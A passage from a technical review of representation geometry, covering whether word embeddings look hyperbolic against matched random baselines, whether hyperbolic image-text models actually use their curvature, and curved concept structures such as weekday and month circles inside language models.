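The same problem can affect comparisons within one network. *Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) gives relative deltas of 0.31, 0.24, 0.18 and 0.18 for successive stages of SegFormer, a model that labels the pixels of an image, and treats the fall as a sign of stronger hierarchy in the coarser features. But SegFormer's later stages have more dimensions, which would lower delta even for random points.

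For a fair comparison, random points must have the same number of dimensions as the real embeddings and vary unevenly across directions in the same way. *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings* (2025) compared three language models trained on DNA with Gaussian points of equal dimension. Two of the models had significantly lower deltas than the random points, and the third had a substantially higher one. But real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so the distances between them depend mainly on a few directions. This makes the distances less alike and raises delta.

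### GloVe and Word2Vec against matched random points

Quigley, whose study appeared in December 2026, compared GloVe and Word2Vec with three kinds of random points, or nulls. Both embeddings have 300 dimensions. From the 100,000 most frequent words in each, Quigley drew 2,000, taking equal numbers from ten frequency bands, and scaled every vector to length 1. The nulls preserve different features of the data:

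- The isotropic null has the same number of points and dimensions, with equal spread in every direction.
- The covariance-matched null is a Gaussian cloud with the same mean and covariance as the embedding. It reproduces the uneven spread but contains no clusters, branches or curved surfaces.
- The permuted null shuffles each coordinate among the words. Every coordinate keeps its own distribution, but the correlations between coordinates disappear.

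Quigley scaled the random vectors to length 1 too, and drew ten sets of them for each null. The main comparison is with the covariance-matched null. In the table, Quigley's delta ratios are doubled to match Khrulkov's scale, and differences are in standard deviations of the null.

| Measure | GloVe | Null | Difference | Word2Vec | Null | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 25.9 | 60.6 | −118 | 27.2 | 71.3 | −125 |
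| Relative delta | 0.191 | 0.214 | −1.3 | 0.172 | 0.200 | −2.0 |
| Mean Ollivier-Ricci curvature | 0.167 | 0.075 | +45 | 0.134 | 0.052 | +146 |

The embeddings are hard to distinguish from random points by their delta. Khrulkov's formula gives a recommended curvature of −0.57 for GloVe, but also −0.45 for the Gaussian cloud, which has no hierarchy. The comparison depends on the choice of null. GloVe's delta is 3.7 standard deviations above the isotropic null, which would make GloVe less tree-like than noise, but 1.3 below the covariance-matched null.

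The embeddings may still contain some tree structure. Delta was slightly below the covariance-matched average in both embeddings, and it stayed below when Quigley removed dense clusters of words and repeated the test. A pooled test over many samples might find a small real effect. Quigley also looked for a hierarchy above the level of individual words by grouping the words into hundreds of clusters and testing the clusters' centres. Their deltas fell on both sides of the null, within two standard deviations, so the test didn't settle whether such a hierarchy exists.

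The difference in dimension is much larger. The Levina-Bickel estimator, which Quigley used, measures how quickly the distances to a point's twenty nearest neighbours grow. In many dimensions, the twentieth neighbour is hardly farther away than the first. If r₁ to r₂₀ are the distances in order, the estimate is 1 divided by the average of log(r₂₀/rⱼ) over the first nineteen neighbours. An estimate of 26 means that the twentieth neighbour is typically about 4% farther away than the nearer ones, compared with less than 2% for an estimate of 61. The null clouds fill all 300 dimensions but get estimates of only 61 to 71, so one shouldn't take 26 literally as the number of dimensions. The comparison does show that words locally occupy fewer dimensions than their covariance would suggest. The region they occupy could still be flat, since a flat sheet of paper also has fewer dimensions than the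 room it is in.

### Why neighbour graphs look positively curved

The random points also have positive Ollivier-Ricci curvature on average, so a positive average for the embeddings is not enough to show that they are curved. A simple case shows why random points can score above zero. In Quigley's version, each of a point's fifteen neighbours holds 1/30 of that point's sand pile. Suppose that all points are the same distance d apart, and that x and y are neighbours of each other but have no neighbours in common. Then 1/30 of x's pile is already on y, and 1/30 of y's pile is already on x. This sand can stay where it is, and the other 28/30 has to move a distance d. The curvature is therefore 1 − 28/30, or 0.067, which is close to the averages of 0.075 and 0.052 in the two nulls. Each neighbour that x and y share would add 0.033.

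Two linked words in GloVe share 7.3 neighbours on average, compared with 2.4 in the null model. For Word2Vec the figures are 4.7 and 1.05. Discrete clusters account for only part of this extra overlap. The densest clusters in Word2Vec were lists of things such as athletes, first names, surnames and cities in news datelines. Removing seven of them left 91% of the excess curvature, and removing GloVe's three dense clusters left 73%.

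But overlap is only loosely related to the curvature of a surface. Points in a region of lower dimension share more neighbours even if the region is flat, and Quigley notes that the excess curvature and the low dimension may be two measurements of the same property. Counting how many words lie within a given distance is also inconclusive. The exponential growth expected in hyperbolic space and the power law expected in flat space both fit the counts for normalised vectors, each explaining at least 99.6% of the variation.

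### Retraining on shuffled text

Embeddings could differ from Gaussian points because of the meanings of words, or only because of word frequencies and the training method. Quigley tested this by training new embeddings on the first 500 million tokens of an English Wikipedia dataset, and on three copies with the tokens shuffled within blocks of 100 million. Shuffling keeps the frequency of every word but destroys its contexts. Quigley used two training methods, GloVe and skip-gram. Skip-gram belongs to the Word2Vec family and learns to predict the words around a given word.

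On intact text, skip-gram had an intrinsic dimension of 27.2, which was 33.8 below its null of 61.0. On shuffled text, its dimension was 71.1 and its null was 75.6, so the shortfall shrank to 4.6 before rounding. GloVe's shortfall of 21.6 disappeared. The low dimension therefore depends mostly on which words occur together, as one would expect if it were related to meaning.

Skip-gram's curvature exceeded its null by 0.101 on intact text and by 0.092 on shuffled text, so text without meaningful contexts reproduced 91% of the excess. But the two graphs were very different. In the shuffled version, a few words, called hubs, were neighbours of a huge number of others. The best-connected word had 900 links on average, compared with 74 in the intact version. Neighbourhoods overlapped around these hubs, and the measure counted that overlap as positive curvature. The intact version has no such hubs,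 so its excess must arise in another way, which the experiment doesn't identify.

GloVe's curvature was 0.043 above the null for intact text but 0.037 below the null for shuffled text, which suggests that the excess comes from word contexts. However, the shuffled embedding had collapsed onto a few directions, so its null was a thin cloud of points with unusually high curvature. This makes the two results harder to compare.

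These attributions rest on one portion of Wikipedia, with one intact model per method. The released GloVe and Word2Vec embeddings were trained on other, larger collections of text, and the attributions extend to them only because the Wikipedia models gave similar results. Once its points are scaled to length 1, the Gaussian null no longer matches the data's covariance exactly, though for the two released embeddings the mismatch biases the comparison against the low dimension and high curvature that Quigley found. Two samples from the same embedding could also differ by three null standard deviations, so Quigley treats differences below about seven standard deviations as provisional. The differences in dimension and curvature are far larger.

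### When vectors keep their lengths

If the vectors are not scaled to length 1, GloVe's relative delta falls to 0.093, compared with 0.194 for the null, a difference of 5.3 standard deviations. Its neighbour graph also has a hub with 1,553 links, out of a possible 1,999. A graph in which most points connect to a few hubs resembles a star, which is a kind of tree, so the unscaled vectors do seem to have tree-like structure.

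Models trained on shuffled text also have a lower delta than their null. With the original vector lengths, the gap was 122% of the intact model's for skip-gram and 110% for GloVe. Word frequency and vector length are enough to produce the low values, without any hierarchy of meaning.

This matters for the claims about language models because the lengths of their token embeddings also vary with frequency. Menglin Yang's team found that in LLaMA3-8B, the embeddings of common function words such as "to" and "and" had an average length of 0.35, while those of specific words such as "dog" and "purple" averaged 0.57. The team regards this pattern as further evidence of hierarchy, with general words near the centre and specific ones farther out. But the shuffled GloVe models, trained on text with no meaningful contexts, had an average relative delta of 0.098, which is within the range of 0.06 to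 0.12 for LLaMA and Gemma. The two measurements are not strictly comparable, since a prompt contains far fewer than 2,000 tokens and the language models' embeddings have more dimensions. Still, relative deltas of this size are weak evidence for a hierarchy until someone compares them with a suitable null.

### Contextual embeddings

Quigley tested only static embeddings and left contextual ones, the vectors a language model computes for tokens in a particular sentence, to future work. In *Riemannian Geometry for Pre-trained Language Model Embeddings*, Konior, Quemy and colleagues (2026) studied contextual embeddings, but asked whether their geometric features help a classifier.

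They took token vectors from the ninth layer of BERT, an older language model, and trained a small network, the encoder, to compress each vector from 768 numbers to 64. At every token they computed the encoder's Jacobian J, the matrix that describes how a small change in the input changes the output. The 64-by-64 matrix JJᵀ describes how strongly the encoder responds in different directions. They inverted these matrices and combined the inverses for each sentence into a Fréchet mean, the matrix with the smallest total squared distance to all of them. The distance they used is designed for this kind of matrix and makes the space of such matrices curved. They then gave the mean to a linear classifier and, as a baseline, gave the same type of classifier the ordinary average of the original token vectors.

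The method, Riemannian Mean Pooling, beat the baseline on three datasets: CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical; CREAK, which tests whether a commonsense statement is true; and RTE, which tests whether one passage implies another. On FEVER-Symmetric, a set of claims whose wording gives no clue to their truth, the method scored 0.507. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. Konior and colleagues included FEVER-Symmetric as a control and expected the method to fail on it.

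An encoder with random, untrained weights already beat ordinary averaging, and training it added only about 0.02 to the score on each of the three datasets. Konior and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from the way the method combines matrices, rather than from a surface the encoder learned. The gain may also come simply from the classifier's features. A symmetric 64-by-64 matrix contains 2,080 distinct numbers, compared with 768 features in the baseline, and they depend nonlinearly on the token vectors. The curvature in this method belongs to the space of matrices, which the researchers chose. They did not measure the curvature of BERT's embeddings.

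### Has anyone tested for constant curvature?

No published study appears to have tested whether the representations of a current language model have constant curvature. He, Anand and colleagues (2025) probably came closest, with a preliminary analysis in *HELM*. They built neighbour graphs from the final-layer vectors that several popular language models produced for tokens in 1,000 text samples, then calculated Ollivier-Ricci curvature. Most tokens had negative curvature, by widely varying amounts. The researchers concluded that no single curvature could capture the geometry, and gave this as a reason for their model, which combines several curvatures.

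The negative values from He and colleagues don't contradict Quigley's positive ones, because the two calculations differ. Theirs leaves no sand on the point itself and measures distances along the graph. Suppose again that x and y each have fifteen neighbours, with none in common, and that the graph has no shortcuts between their neighbourhoods. Most of the sand must cross three links, from a neighbour of x through x and y to a neighbour of y. The sand travels 41/15 links on average, which gives a curvature of −1.73. With straight-line distances and Quigley's piles, the same equidistant points gave +0.067. A negative average could therefore come from random points in many dimensions, and He and colleagues did not compare their results with random points.

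The variation is also weak evidence against constant curvature. In a finite sample from a flat plane, some linked points share many neighbours and others few by chance, so link curvatures vary even though the plane's curvature is zero everywhere. Link curvatures in GloVe vary more than chance would explain. Quigley found that their standard deviation was 37 null standard deviations above the null's average. But uneven word density could produce this extra variation even if the underlying curvature were constant. A direct test would compare curvature estimates from different regions, as Wilkins-Reeves and McCormick did for coauthorship networks.

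A test for constant curvature would also have to establish that the embeddings form a smooth manifold. Konior and colleagues cite work by Robinson and colleagues suggesting that token embeddings may not form one as a whole, even if some neighbourhoods resemble one. Where they don't, intrinsic curvature in the usual sense is undefined, so it can't be tested for constancy.

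## Do models trained in hyperbolic space use its curvature?

Some models use a space of constant curvature because their designers chose one. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions, scales the outputs of its image and text networks to length 1, which puts every embedding on a sphere regardless of what the model has learned. Hyperbolic models have constant negative curvature because their designers calculate distances with a hyperbolic formula. Training determines only where in the space the embeddings lie, and they may occupy a region too small for curvature to matter.

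### How hyperbolic image-text models work

*Hyperbolic Image-Text Representations* (Desai, Nickel and colleagues, 2023) treats a caption as more general than the photographs it describes, because a caption such as "a dog" fits many photographs and omits details of each. The paper's model, MERU, is meant to place general concepts near the origin of hyperbolic space and specific ones farther out, where there is room for many more of them.

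MERU's two encoders are ordinary Euclidean networks. Curvature enters only at the end, when a formula called the exponential map places each output vector v in hyperbolic space. The map keeps the vector's direction and puts the point at a hyperbolic distance of ‖v‖ (the length of v) from the origin. The point's spatial coordinates then have length

ρ = sinh(√c ‖v‖)/√c,

where −c is the curvature. MERU learns c during training, starting from 1, within limits of 0.1 and 10.

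Training reduces the sum of two penalties, or losses. The contrastive loss brings an image closer to its own caption than to other captions, as in CLIP, but measures hyperbolic distance. The entailment loss is supposed to create the hierarchy. Each caption has a cone that opens away from the origin, and the loss penalises the matching image for lying outside it. The angle between the cone's axis and its edge is

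ω = arcsin(2K/(√c ρ)), with K = 0.1,

so captions farther from the origin have narrower cones. If the fraction exceeds 1, the angle is set at 90 degrees.

*How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?* (Byrman, Das et al., 2026) describes two successors. HyCoCLIP also trains on parts of images and the phrases that describe them. It treats an image of a dog cropped from a street scene as more general than the whole scene, and the phrase "a dog" as more general than the full caption. PHyCLIP splits the embedding among 64 eight-dimensional hyperbolic spaces, each with its own curvature, and averages the distances.

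### The reported gains

Desai and colleagues reported that MERU was competitive with CLIP at classifying and retrieving images, and that its space was easier to interpret. In *Intriguing Properties of Hyperbolic Embeddings in Vision-Language Models*, Ibrahimi, Atigh and colleagues (2024) found that hyperbolic models had spatial awareness that Euclidean ones lacked, handled ambiguity better, and distinguished well between data distributions.

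HyCoCLIP showed larger gains. *ARGENT* (Huynh, Souri and colleagues, 2026) compared small versions of the models trained on the same image collection, GRIT. On ImageNet, a standard classification test, CLIP scored 32.8%, MERU 32.6% and HyCoCLIP 37.3%. The extra crops and phrases do not explain the difference by themselves. *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIP models trained with and without them and found almost identical scores.

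But HyCoCLIP differs from CLIP in its losses as well as its geometry, so these comparisons can't show that curvature is responsible.

### How curved is the region the embeddings occupy?

Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, examined seven published models: three sizes of MERU, two of HyCoCLIP and two of PHyCLIP. Their main measurement is

u = √c ρ,

which combines curvature with distance from the origin. From u they calculate a distortion factor, u/asinh(u), where asinh is the inverse of sinh. This factor has a simple geometric meaning. A hyperbolic circle through the point, centred on the origin, has circumference 2πρ, and dividing that by the circumference of a flat circle with the same radius gives u/asinh(u).

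| u | asinh(u) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.199 | 0.7% |
| 0.37 | 0.362 | 2.2% |
| 0.84 | 0.764 | 10.0% |
| 1.00 | 0.881 | 13.5% |

The largest u for any image tested was 0.37, in PHyCLIP. The maximum was 0.29 for MERU and 0.21 for HyCoCLIP. Captions lay closer to the origin on average. No embedding had a u near 0.84, where distortion reaches 10%. Curvature also had almost no effect on distances between embeddings. In the base-size MERU and HyCoCLIP models, the hyperbolic distance between two points was typically within 0.2% of the straight-line distance between their spatial coordinates.

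In all seven models c had fallen to its lower limit of 0.1, so the limit may have stopped the space from becoming flatter. Kim and colleagues therefore trained new models on 13.1 million image-caption pairs, some with the usual limit and others with a limit of 0.001. The table gives averages for images in the base-size models.

| Model | Lower limit on c | Learned c | ρ | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
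| MERU | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| MERU | 0.001 | 0.029 | 1.05 | 0.18 |
| HyCoCLIP | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| HyCoCLIP | 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.02 | 0.19 |
| PHyCLIP | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| PHyCLIP | 0.001 | 0.014 | 1.56 | 0.19 |

HyCoCLIP's curvature fell by a factor of ten, but its embeddings moved outwards and u hardly changed. Its performance also changed little. Retrieval scores on COCO, a set of captioned photographs, rose by 1.0 and 1.6 percentage points, and the ImageNet score fell by about 0.35.

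The learned c partly reflects a choice of units. Multiplying every coordinate by 10 and dividing c by 100 makes all distances ten times longer but leaves u and the cones' angles the same. The contrastive loss divides distances by a learned temperature, so a tenfold rise in temperature cancels the change. Alvarado concludes that a fitted curvature can have several equally good interpretations unless something else fixes the scale. A model with a stated curvature of −1 could be using a flatter region than one with −0.01. The stated curvature therefore doesn't show that the model uses curvature, and a useful report would give the distribution of u.

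### Cones that are too wide to rank concepts

A nearly flat space can still contain a hierarchy, because general concepts can lie near the origin in flat space too. Kim and colleagues therefore tested for the hierarchy separately, starting with the cones.

A cone reaches its maximum angle of 90 degrees when u is 0.2 or less. The average u for full captions was between 0.17 and 0.19 in the published MERU models and between 0.12 and 0.14 in the other two families. At these values, a caption's cone fills the half of the space on its outward side. In the retrained models with the usual limit on c, fewer than 0.5% of images lay outside their caption's cone for HyCoCLIP, 3–5% for MERU and 9–14% for PHyCLIP. Such low rates are easy to achieve with cones this wide, so they are weak evidence of a learned hierarchy.

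The cones still exclude some images, and matching images usually fell inside them far more often than randomly paired ones. But the contrastive loss already makes matching images and captions point in similar directions, which could produce this difference without any ordering from general to specific.

### Are general concepts closer to the origin?

For a more direct test, Kim and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a dataset that sorts 100 classes into 20 broader groups. They counted how often a class lay farther from the origin than its own group, then compared this with counts for randomly shuffled pairs. The shuffled pairs control for the possibility that classes lie farther from the origin than groups for an unrelated reason, such as longer prompts.

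None of the seven published models did detectably better on true pairs than on shuffled ones. The largest gap was about 5 percentage points, in favor of the shuffled pairs. But in simulations, the test reached an 80% detection rate only when the true excess was about 13.5 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

The shuffling test also misses a hierarchy in which every group lies closer to the origin than every class. If all groups were at radius 1 and all classes at radius 2, every true pair would be in order, but so would every shuffled pair, and the test would find no excess. This was not the case in the base-size models, where only 35–61% of true pairs were in order.

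Other tests did find small radial signals:

- Within the branches of the CIFAR-100 hierarchy, the base-size MERU model had a small difference in vector length between general and specific concepts. HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP had no detectable difference.
- Full captions tended to lie farther out than phrases describing part of the same image, and this held more often for true pairs than for shuffled ones. In CLIP, before scaling to length 1, the order was reversed. Vector length nevertheless added very little to what the angle between the embeddings already revealed about which captions and phrases belonged together.
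- Kim and colleagues also followed paths towards the origin and looked up the nearest concepts in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. When they allowed only a concept's own ancestors as answers, all four models in the main test showed weak ordering. With the whole hierarchy available, only the small MERU model did, and none met the standard they had set in advance for a usable hierarchy.

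Angles also account for a result that earlier work treated as a sign of hierarchy. According to Kim and colleagues, Ibrahimi's team found that distances in hyperbolic models correlate better with distances in a taxonomy. Kim and colleagues reproduced this pattern using only the angles between embeddings. The correlation was 0.49 for MERU and 0.37 for CLIP. For MERU, angle explained 23.9% of the variation in taxonomic distance, and adding the difference in vector length raised this by only about 0.1 percentage points. The highest correlation, 0.51, came from the retrained HyCoCLIP whose c had fallen to 0.009.

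### Why training lowers the curvature

Training can reduce the entailment loss by lowering the curvature c, which widens the cones and can bring images inside them without the model learning which concepts are more general. For a caption with ρ = 1, the cone's angle is 11.5 degrees when c = 1, 39 degrees when c = 0.1, and 90 degrees when c = 0.04.

Kim and colleagues measured how strongly each loss pushed c up or down in six training runs of MERU and HyCoCLIP. While c was falling from 1 to 0.1, the entailment loss pushed it down at every step, usually much harder than the contrastive loss pushed it up. With the entailment loss, c reached its lower limit of 0.1 after about 7,400 steps on average.

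Removing that loss delayed the fall, but c still reached the limit after about 10,000 steps. In these runs, u first rose to 1.6 or 1.7, enough for a distortion of around 30%, then shrank to about 0.34 by step 11,000. Two runs that continued to step 40,000 ended near 0.10. Training can reach a strongly curved region, but under these recipes it doesn't stay there. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, may have caused part of the shrinkage, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

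### Removing hyperbolic space altogether

If curvature has so little effect, a model should work just as well without it. Byrman and colleagues tested this with MERU, HyCoCLIP, PHyCLIP and their own implementation of ARGENT, a newer model, in two sizes each. They trained all eight on CC3M, a collection of about 3 million captioned images, then removed the exponential map and compared the vectors by straight-line distance. Average classification accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every model, and average retrieval by at most 0.23. The published versions of MERU and HyCoCLIP were trained on much more data. MERU scored 37.5% on ImageNet and HyCoCLIP scored 45.8%, with or without the map.

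Curvature might still have helped during training. To check, Byrman and colleagues trained flat versions from scratch with the same losses. The flat version had the higher average classification score in six of the eight comparisons and the higher average retrieval score in seven. Each model was trained only once and the differences were small, so this doesn't show that flat space is better. But the flat models arranged captions and images at nearly the same distances from the origin, so the losses can produce that arrangement without curvature.

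In the same experiment, HyCoCLIP kept its advantage over MERU without hyperbolic space. In the base-size hyperbolic models trained on CC3M, HyCoCLIP scored 19.9% on ImageNet and MERU 16.7%. In the flat versions, the scores were 21.2% and 17.2%.

These results matter for tools that rely on the models' geometry. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, proposes a method for interpreting image models that is supposed to derive a hierarchy of concepts from the geometry of pretrained hyperbolic models. Any hierarchy the method finds could instead come from the angles between embeddings or from the losses.

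### Could a different training method use the curvature?

Huynh and colleagues designed ARGENT to prevent the cones from becoming too wide. They noticed, independently of Kim's team, that a model can widen a cone by moving its caption towards the origin, so they replaced the cones with a penalty on the angle between the outward direction from the general concept and the direction to the specific one. They also added a penalty, ρ² − log ρ, on the length ρ of the spatial coordinates, to keep embeddings from drifting too close to the origin or too far from it. ARGENT scored 0.9 to 1.7 points higher than HyCoCLIP on ImageNet, depending on model size, and did better on a test of whether captions of increasing detail entail an image.

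Kim and colleagues could not examine ARGENT because its trained models were unavailable, but there are reasons to doubt that it uses much curvature. The length penalty is smallest at ρ = 0.71. With c = 0.1 this gives u = 0.22, and even with c = 1 the distortion would be only 7%. In Byrman's implementation, c again fell to 0.1, and removing the exponential map made little difference. But Byrman used a much smaller dataset than the original, so the original model could behave differently.

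AURORA, which Luo and colleagues introduced in October 2026, matches images and captions by the angle between them and uses distance from the origin only to order concepts. A specific concept must lie farther out than a general one, by a margin that grows with the angle between them. The small version scored 41.5% on ImageNet, compared with 37.6% for ARGENT in the same table. But the exponential map preserves angles at the origin and distances from it, so the matching score and the ordering rule can both be calculated from the flat vectors, with √c only as a scale factor. Curvature otherwise affects training only through a length penalty like ARGENT's. AURORA's results therefore support separating angle from radius, but they are not evidence that hyperbolic geometry helps.

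Curvature can make a large difference in other settings. Alvarado describes five-dimensional embeddings that were trained directly on WordNet's noun hierarchy and used to predict missing links. Hyperbolic embeddings achieved an average precision of 0.825, compared with 0.024 for Euclidean ones. The image-text models have 512 dimensions and learn from captions, so they have far more room to represent the hierarchy but less direct information about it. Kim and colleagues also cite work by Bansal and Benton in which high-dimensional Euclidean embeddings represented WordNet competitively.

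## What curved structures have been found inside language models?

A cloud of thousands of word embeddings may have no recognisable shape even if the activations for a single concept have one. Many researchers therefore study one concept at a time, usually one with known values, such as the days of the week or the years of a century. They have found loops, bent lines and a few surfaces. Loops and lines have no intrinsic curvature, so most of these findings concern extrinsic curvature.

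### How researchers find a structure

The first step is to write prompts that differ only in the value of the concept. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, put each day of the week into twenty sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". They recorded the activation at the day's name and averaged each day's activations over the twenty sentences, which gave one point per day and removed most of the variation between sentences.

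Each point still has thousands of coordinates. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two or three of these directions, called components, can leave out part of the shape. The weekday and month loops in layer 8 of Mistral 7B look like circles in two components, but Modell and colleagues found that they also bend up and down in a third.

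Gupta and colleagues then drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages in calendar order. Such a curve can be drawn through the points in any order, so they also looked for the shortest closed route through them. That route visited the days in calendar order. There are 360 closed routes through seven points, so this would rarely happen by chance.

Concepts with more values allow stronger tests. Modell and colleagues took activations for the years of the twentieth century from layer 7 of GPT-2 small and linked each one to its ten nearest neighbours. They measured each activation's distance along these links from the average for 1900. Ranking by this distance put the activations almost exactly in date order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trained linear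 probes to predict the year from word embeddings, using 60 years between 1900 and 2020, and tested them on the remaining years. Using more principal components made the predictions more precise, until there were about as many components as training years and the probes overfitted.

### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles without choosing the concepts in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In layer 7 of GPT-2, three groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. They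 also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

They were testing the linear representation hypothesis, which makes two claims. The first is that a model represents each concept along a single direction, with the position along it giving the concept's strength or value. The second is that an activation is a sum of a few such directions. The circles conflict with the first claim. Suppose the days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. Along the direction from the centre to Monday, Monday is at 1, but Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62, so a second direction is needed to tell Tuesday from Sunday.

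A two-dimensional picture could still come from simpler parts, such as two independent features or several features that never occur together. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by how poorly these simpler explanations fit. Days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th, so the score does pick out the circles, but some groups that nobody has interpreted scored higher.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. They then moved the activation for the starting day or month to another day's or month's position on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this affected the answers almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with the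 one from a prompt that used that other day or month. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems, about as many as guessing would get.

Engels and colleagues kept the second claim and relaxed the first. In their version, an activation is a sum of features that may each occupy several dimensions, in subspaces nearly at right angles to each other. Modell and colleagues write this as

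h(x) = Σ ρ(x) v(x),

with one term for each feature present in the input x. The number ρ(x) is the feature's strength, and v(x) is a vector of length 1 in its subspace. In the original hypothesis each v is fixed. In the relaxed one it can move along a curve as the feature's value changes, for example from 1910 to 1920.

### Is the weekday circle continuous?

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that a curve fitted through the activations for the seven days of the week is also meaningful between those seven points. In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" shifted the activation for Monday towards Sunday, and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday.

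Gupta and colleagues reproduced this shift in Llama 3.1 8B but found it was small. They combined 22 clock times with the seven days in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}". 99.8% of the variation between the averages for different hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. Within the plane, the time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

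Uncertainty between two days didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, along the line from the centre to one of the two days. When neither day was favoured, the average distance from the centre was 21–27% shorter than when the prompt was certain.

In tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in the name of a day, activations for the same day were so widely scattered that they seemed to fill the circle. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell from 0.65 of the circle's radius to 0.23, leaving seven separate clusters, because the preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together.

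If no natural input is represented between Monday and Tuesday, the arc joining them comes from the fitting method, and its length doesn't measure anything in the model. The result also makes weekdays a weaker counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. Seven fixed directions, each weakening as confidence falls, are close to what the original hypothesis describes, although it doesn't predict their arrangement in calendar order. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are discrete, so concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, could behave differently.

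### Why the curves bend

Modell and colleagues suggest that a concept is easier for a model to use when its representation is curved. Each layer of a network relies heavily on weighted sums of its input's coordinates. If a quantity z between 0 and 1 is stored along a straight line, any weighted sum of the coordinates rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant as z increases. If the model instead stores the pair (z, z²), which lies on a curve, the weighted sum z − z² is 0 at both ends and peaks at 0.25 in the middle. A later layer could then pick out middle values, such as the 1940s, with a single weighted sum. Adding further powers of z would allow more complicated functions and bend the curve through more dimensions.

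Karkada and colleagues trace the bending to the training text. For every pair of words, they compare how often the two occur near each other, P(i,j), with what their separate frequencies P(i) and P(j) would predict. The result is approximately

log [P(i,j) / (P(i) P(j))].

Models of the Word2Vec type approximately learn the main eigenvectors of the table of these values. For two months, the value depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, so moving every month forward by one leaves their part of the table nearly unchanged. The eigenvectors of a table with this symmetry are sine and cosine waves. If the year runs from x = −1 to x = 1, the embedding of a month at position x is therefore proportional to

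(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …).

The first pair of coordinates traces a circle once a year, and the later pairs add ripples. In the text that Karkada and colleagues measured, the tendency of two months to occur together falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. With many evenly spaced dates, this gives

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)),

where σ sets how slowly the tendency falls. For σ = 1, the second pair is about half the size of the first and the third about a third. This is why a plot of two components shows a circle and a third component shows bends.

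Years don't wrap around, so their waves have different frequencies and the curve stays open. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, the curve has kinks at the two world wars because the many articles about those years disturb the symmetry. The mathematics covers only word embeddings, but the predicted shapes also matched activations from Gemma 2 2B, a transformer.

The months form a circle even without direct information about which months occur together. When Karkada and colleagues set the table's entries for pairs of months to zero, embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in order around a circle. The order can be recovered from how often the months occur with other words. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order.

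Similar ripples appear in a study of character counting by Gurnee and colleagues (2025). According to Karkada and colleagues, the model represents character counts along a rippled curve and uses the curve to decide when to start a new line. But ripples are expected for any ordered concept whose words occur together less as they get farther apart, so ripples alone don't show that a model computes with a curve.

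The two explanations imply different distances between nearby dates. Modell's proof that lengths along the curve match lengths in the concept requires similarity to depend smoothly on squared distance. Under that condition, halving a short interval of time halves the straight-line distance between its ends. If similarity instead falls off exponentially, halving the interval shortens that distance by only 29%, and the total length of the curve keeps growing as one adds dates. Using fewer dimensions removes the fastest ripples, so the length is finite but depends on how many ripples remain.

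### A model's estimate of a distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that does vary continuously. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The activations must therefore encode the distribution's mean and standard deviation in some form, and the researchers knew the true values of both.

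At layer 14, raising the mean from 300 to 700 while keeping the standard deviation at 100 moved the activations along a smooth, strongly bent curve. Raising the standard deviation from 20 to 200 while keeping the mean at 500 moved them along a second curve at right angles to the first.

Sarfati and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to identify which of nine means a list came from. Accuracy on held-out activations rose from 0.87 at layer 0 to 0.99 at layer 15. High accuracy doesn't show whether the activations lie on a curve, because a linear classifier can also divide a straight line into nine segments. The classifier's weights are more informative, because each mean has its own weight vector, and for a straight line the differences between these vectors could all lie along one direction. Instead, the direction of the differences turned gradually as the mean increased, and the researchers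 could estimate the vector for a mean of 350 from the vectors for neighbouring means.

A classifier trained to separate 300 from 350 also did worse on pairs of larger means, which Sarfati and colleagues attribute to the bending. This inference holds only if the classifier's threshold is reset for each pair. Otherwise, a threshold between 300 and 350 would put 350 and 400 on the same side even on a straight line.

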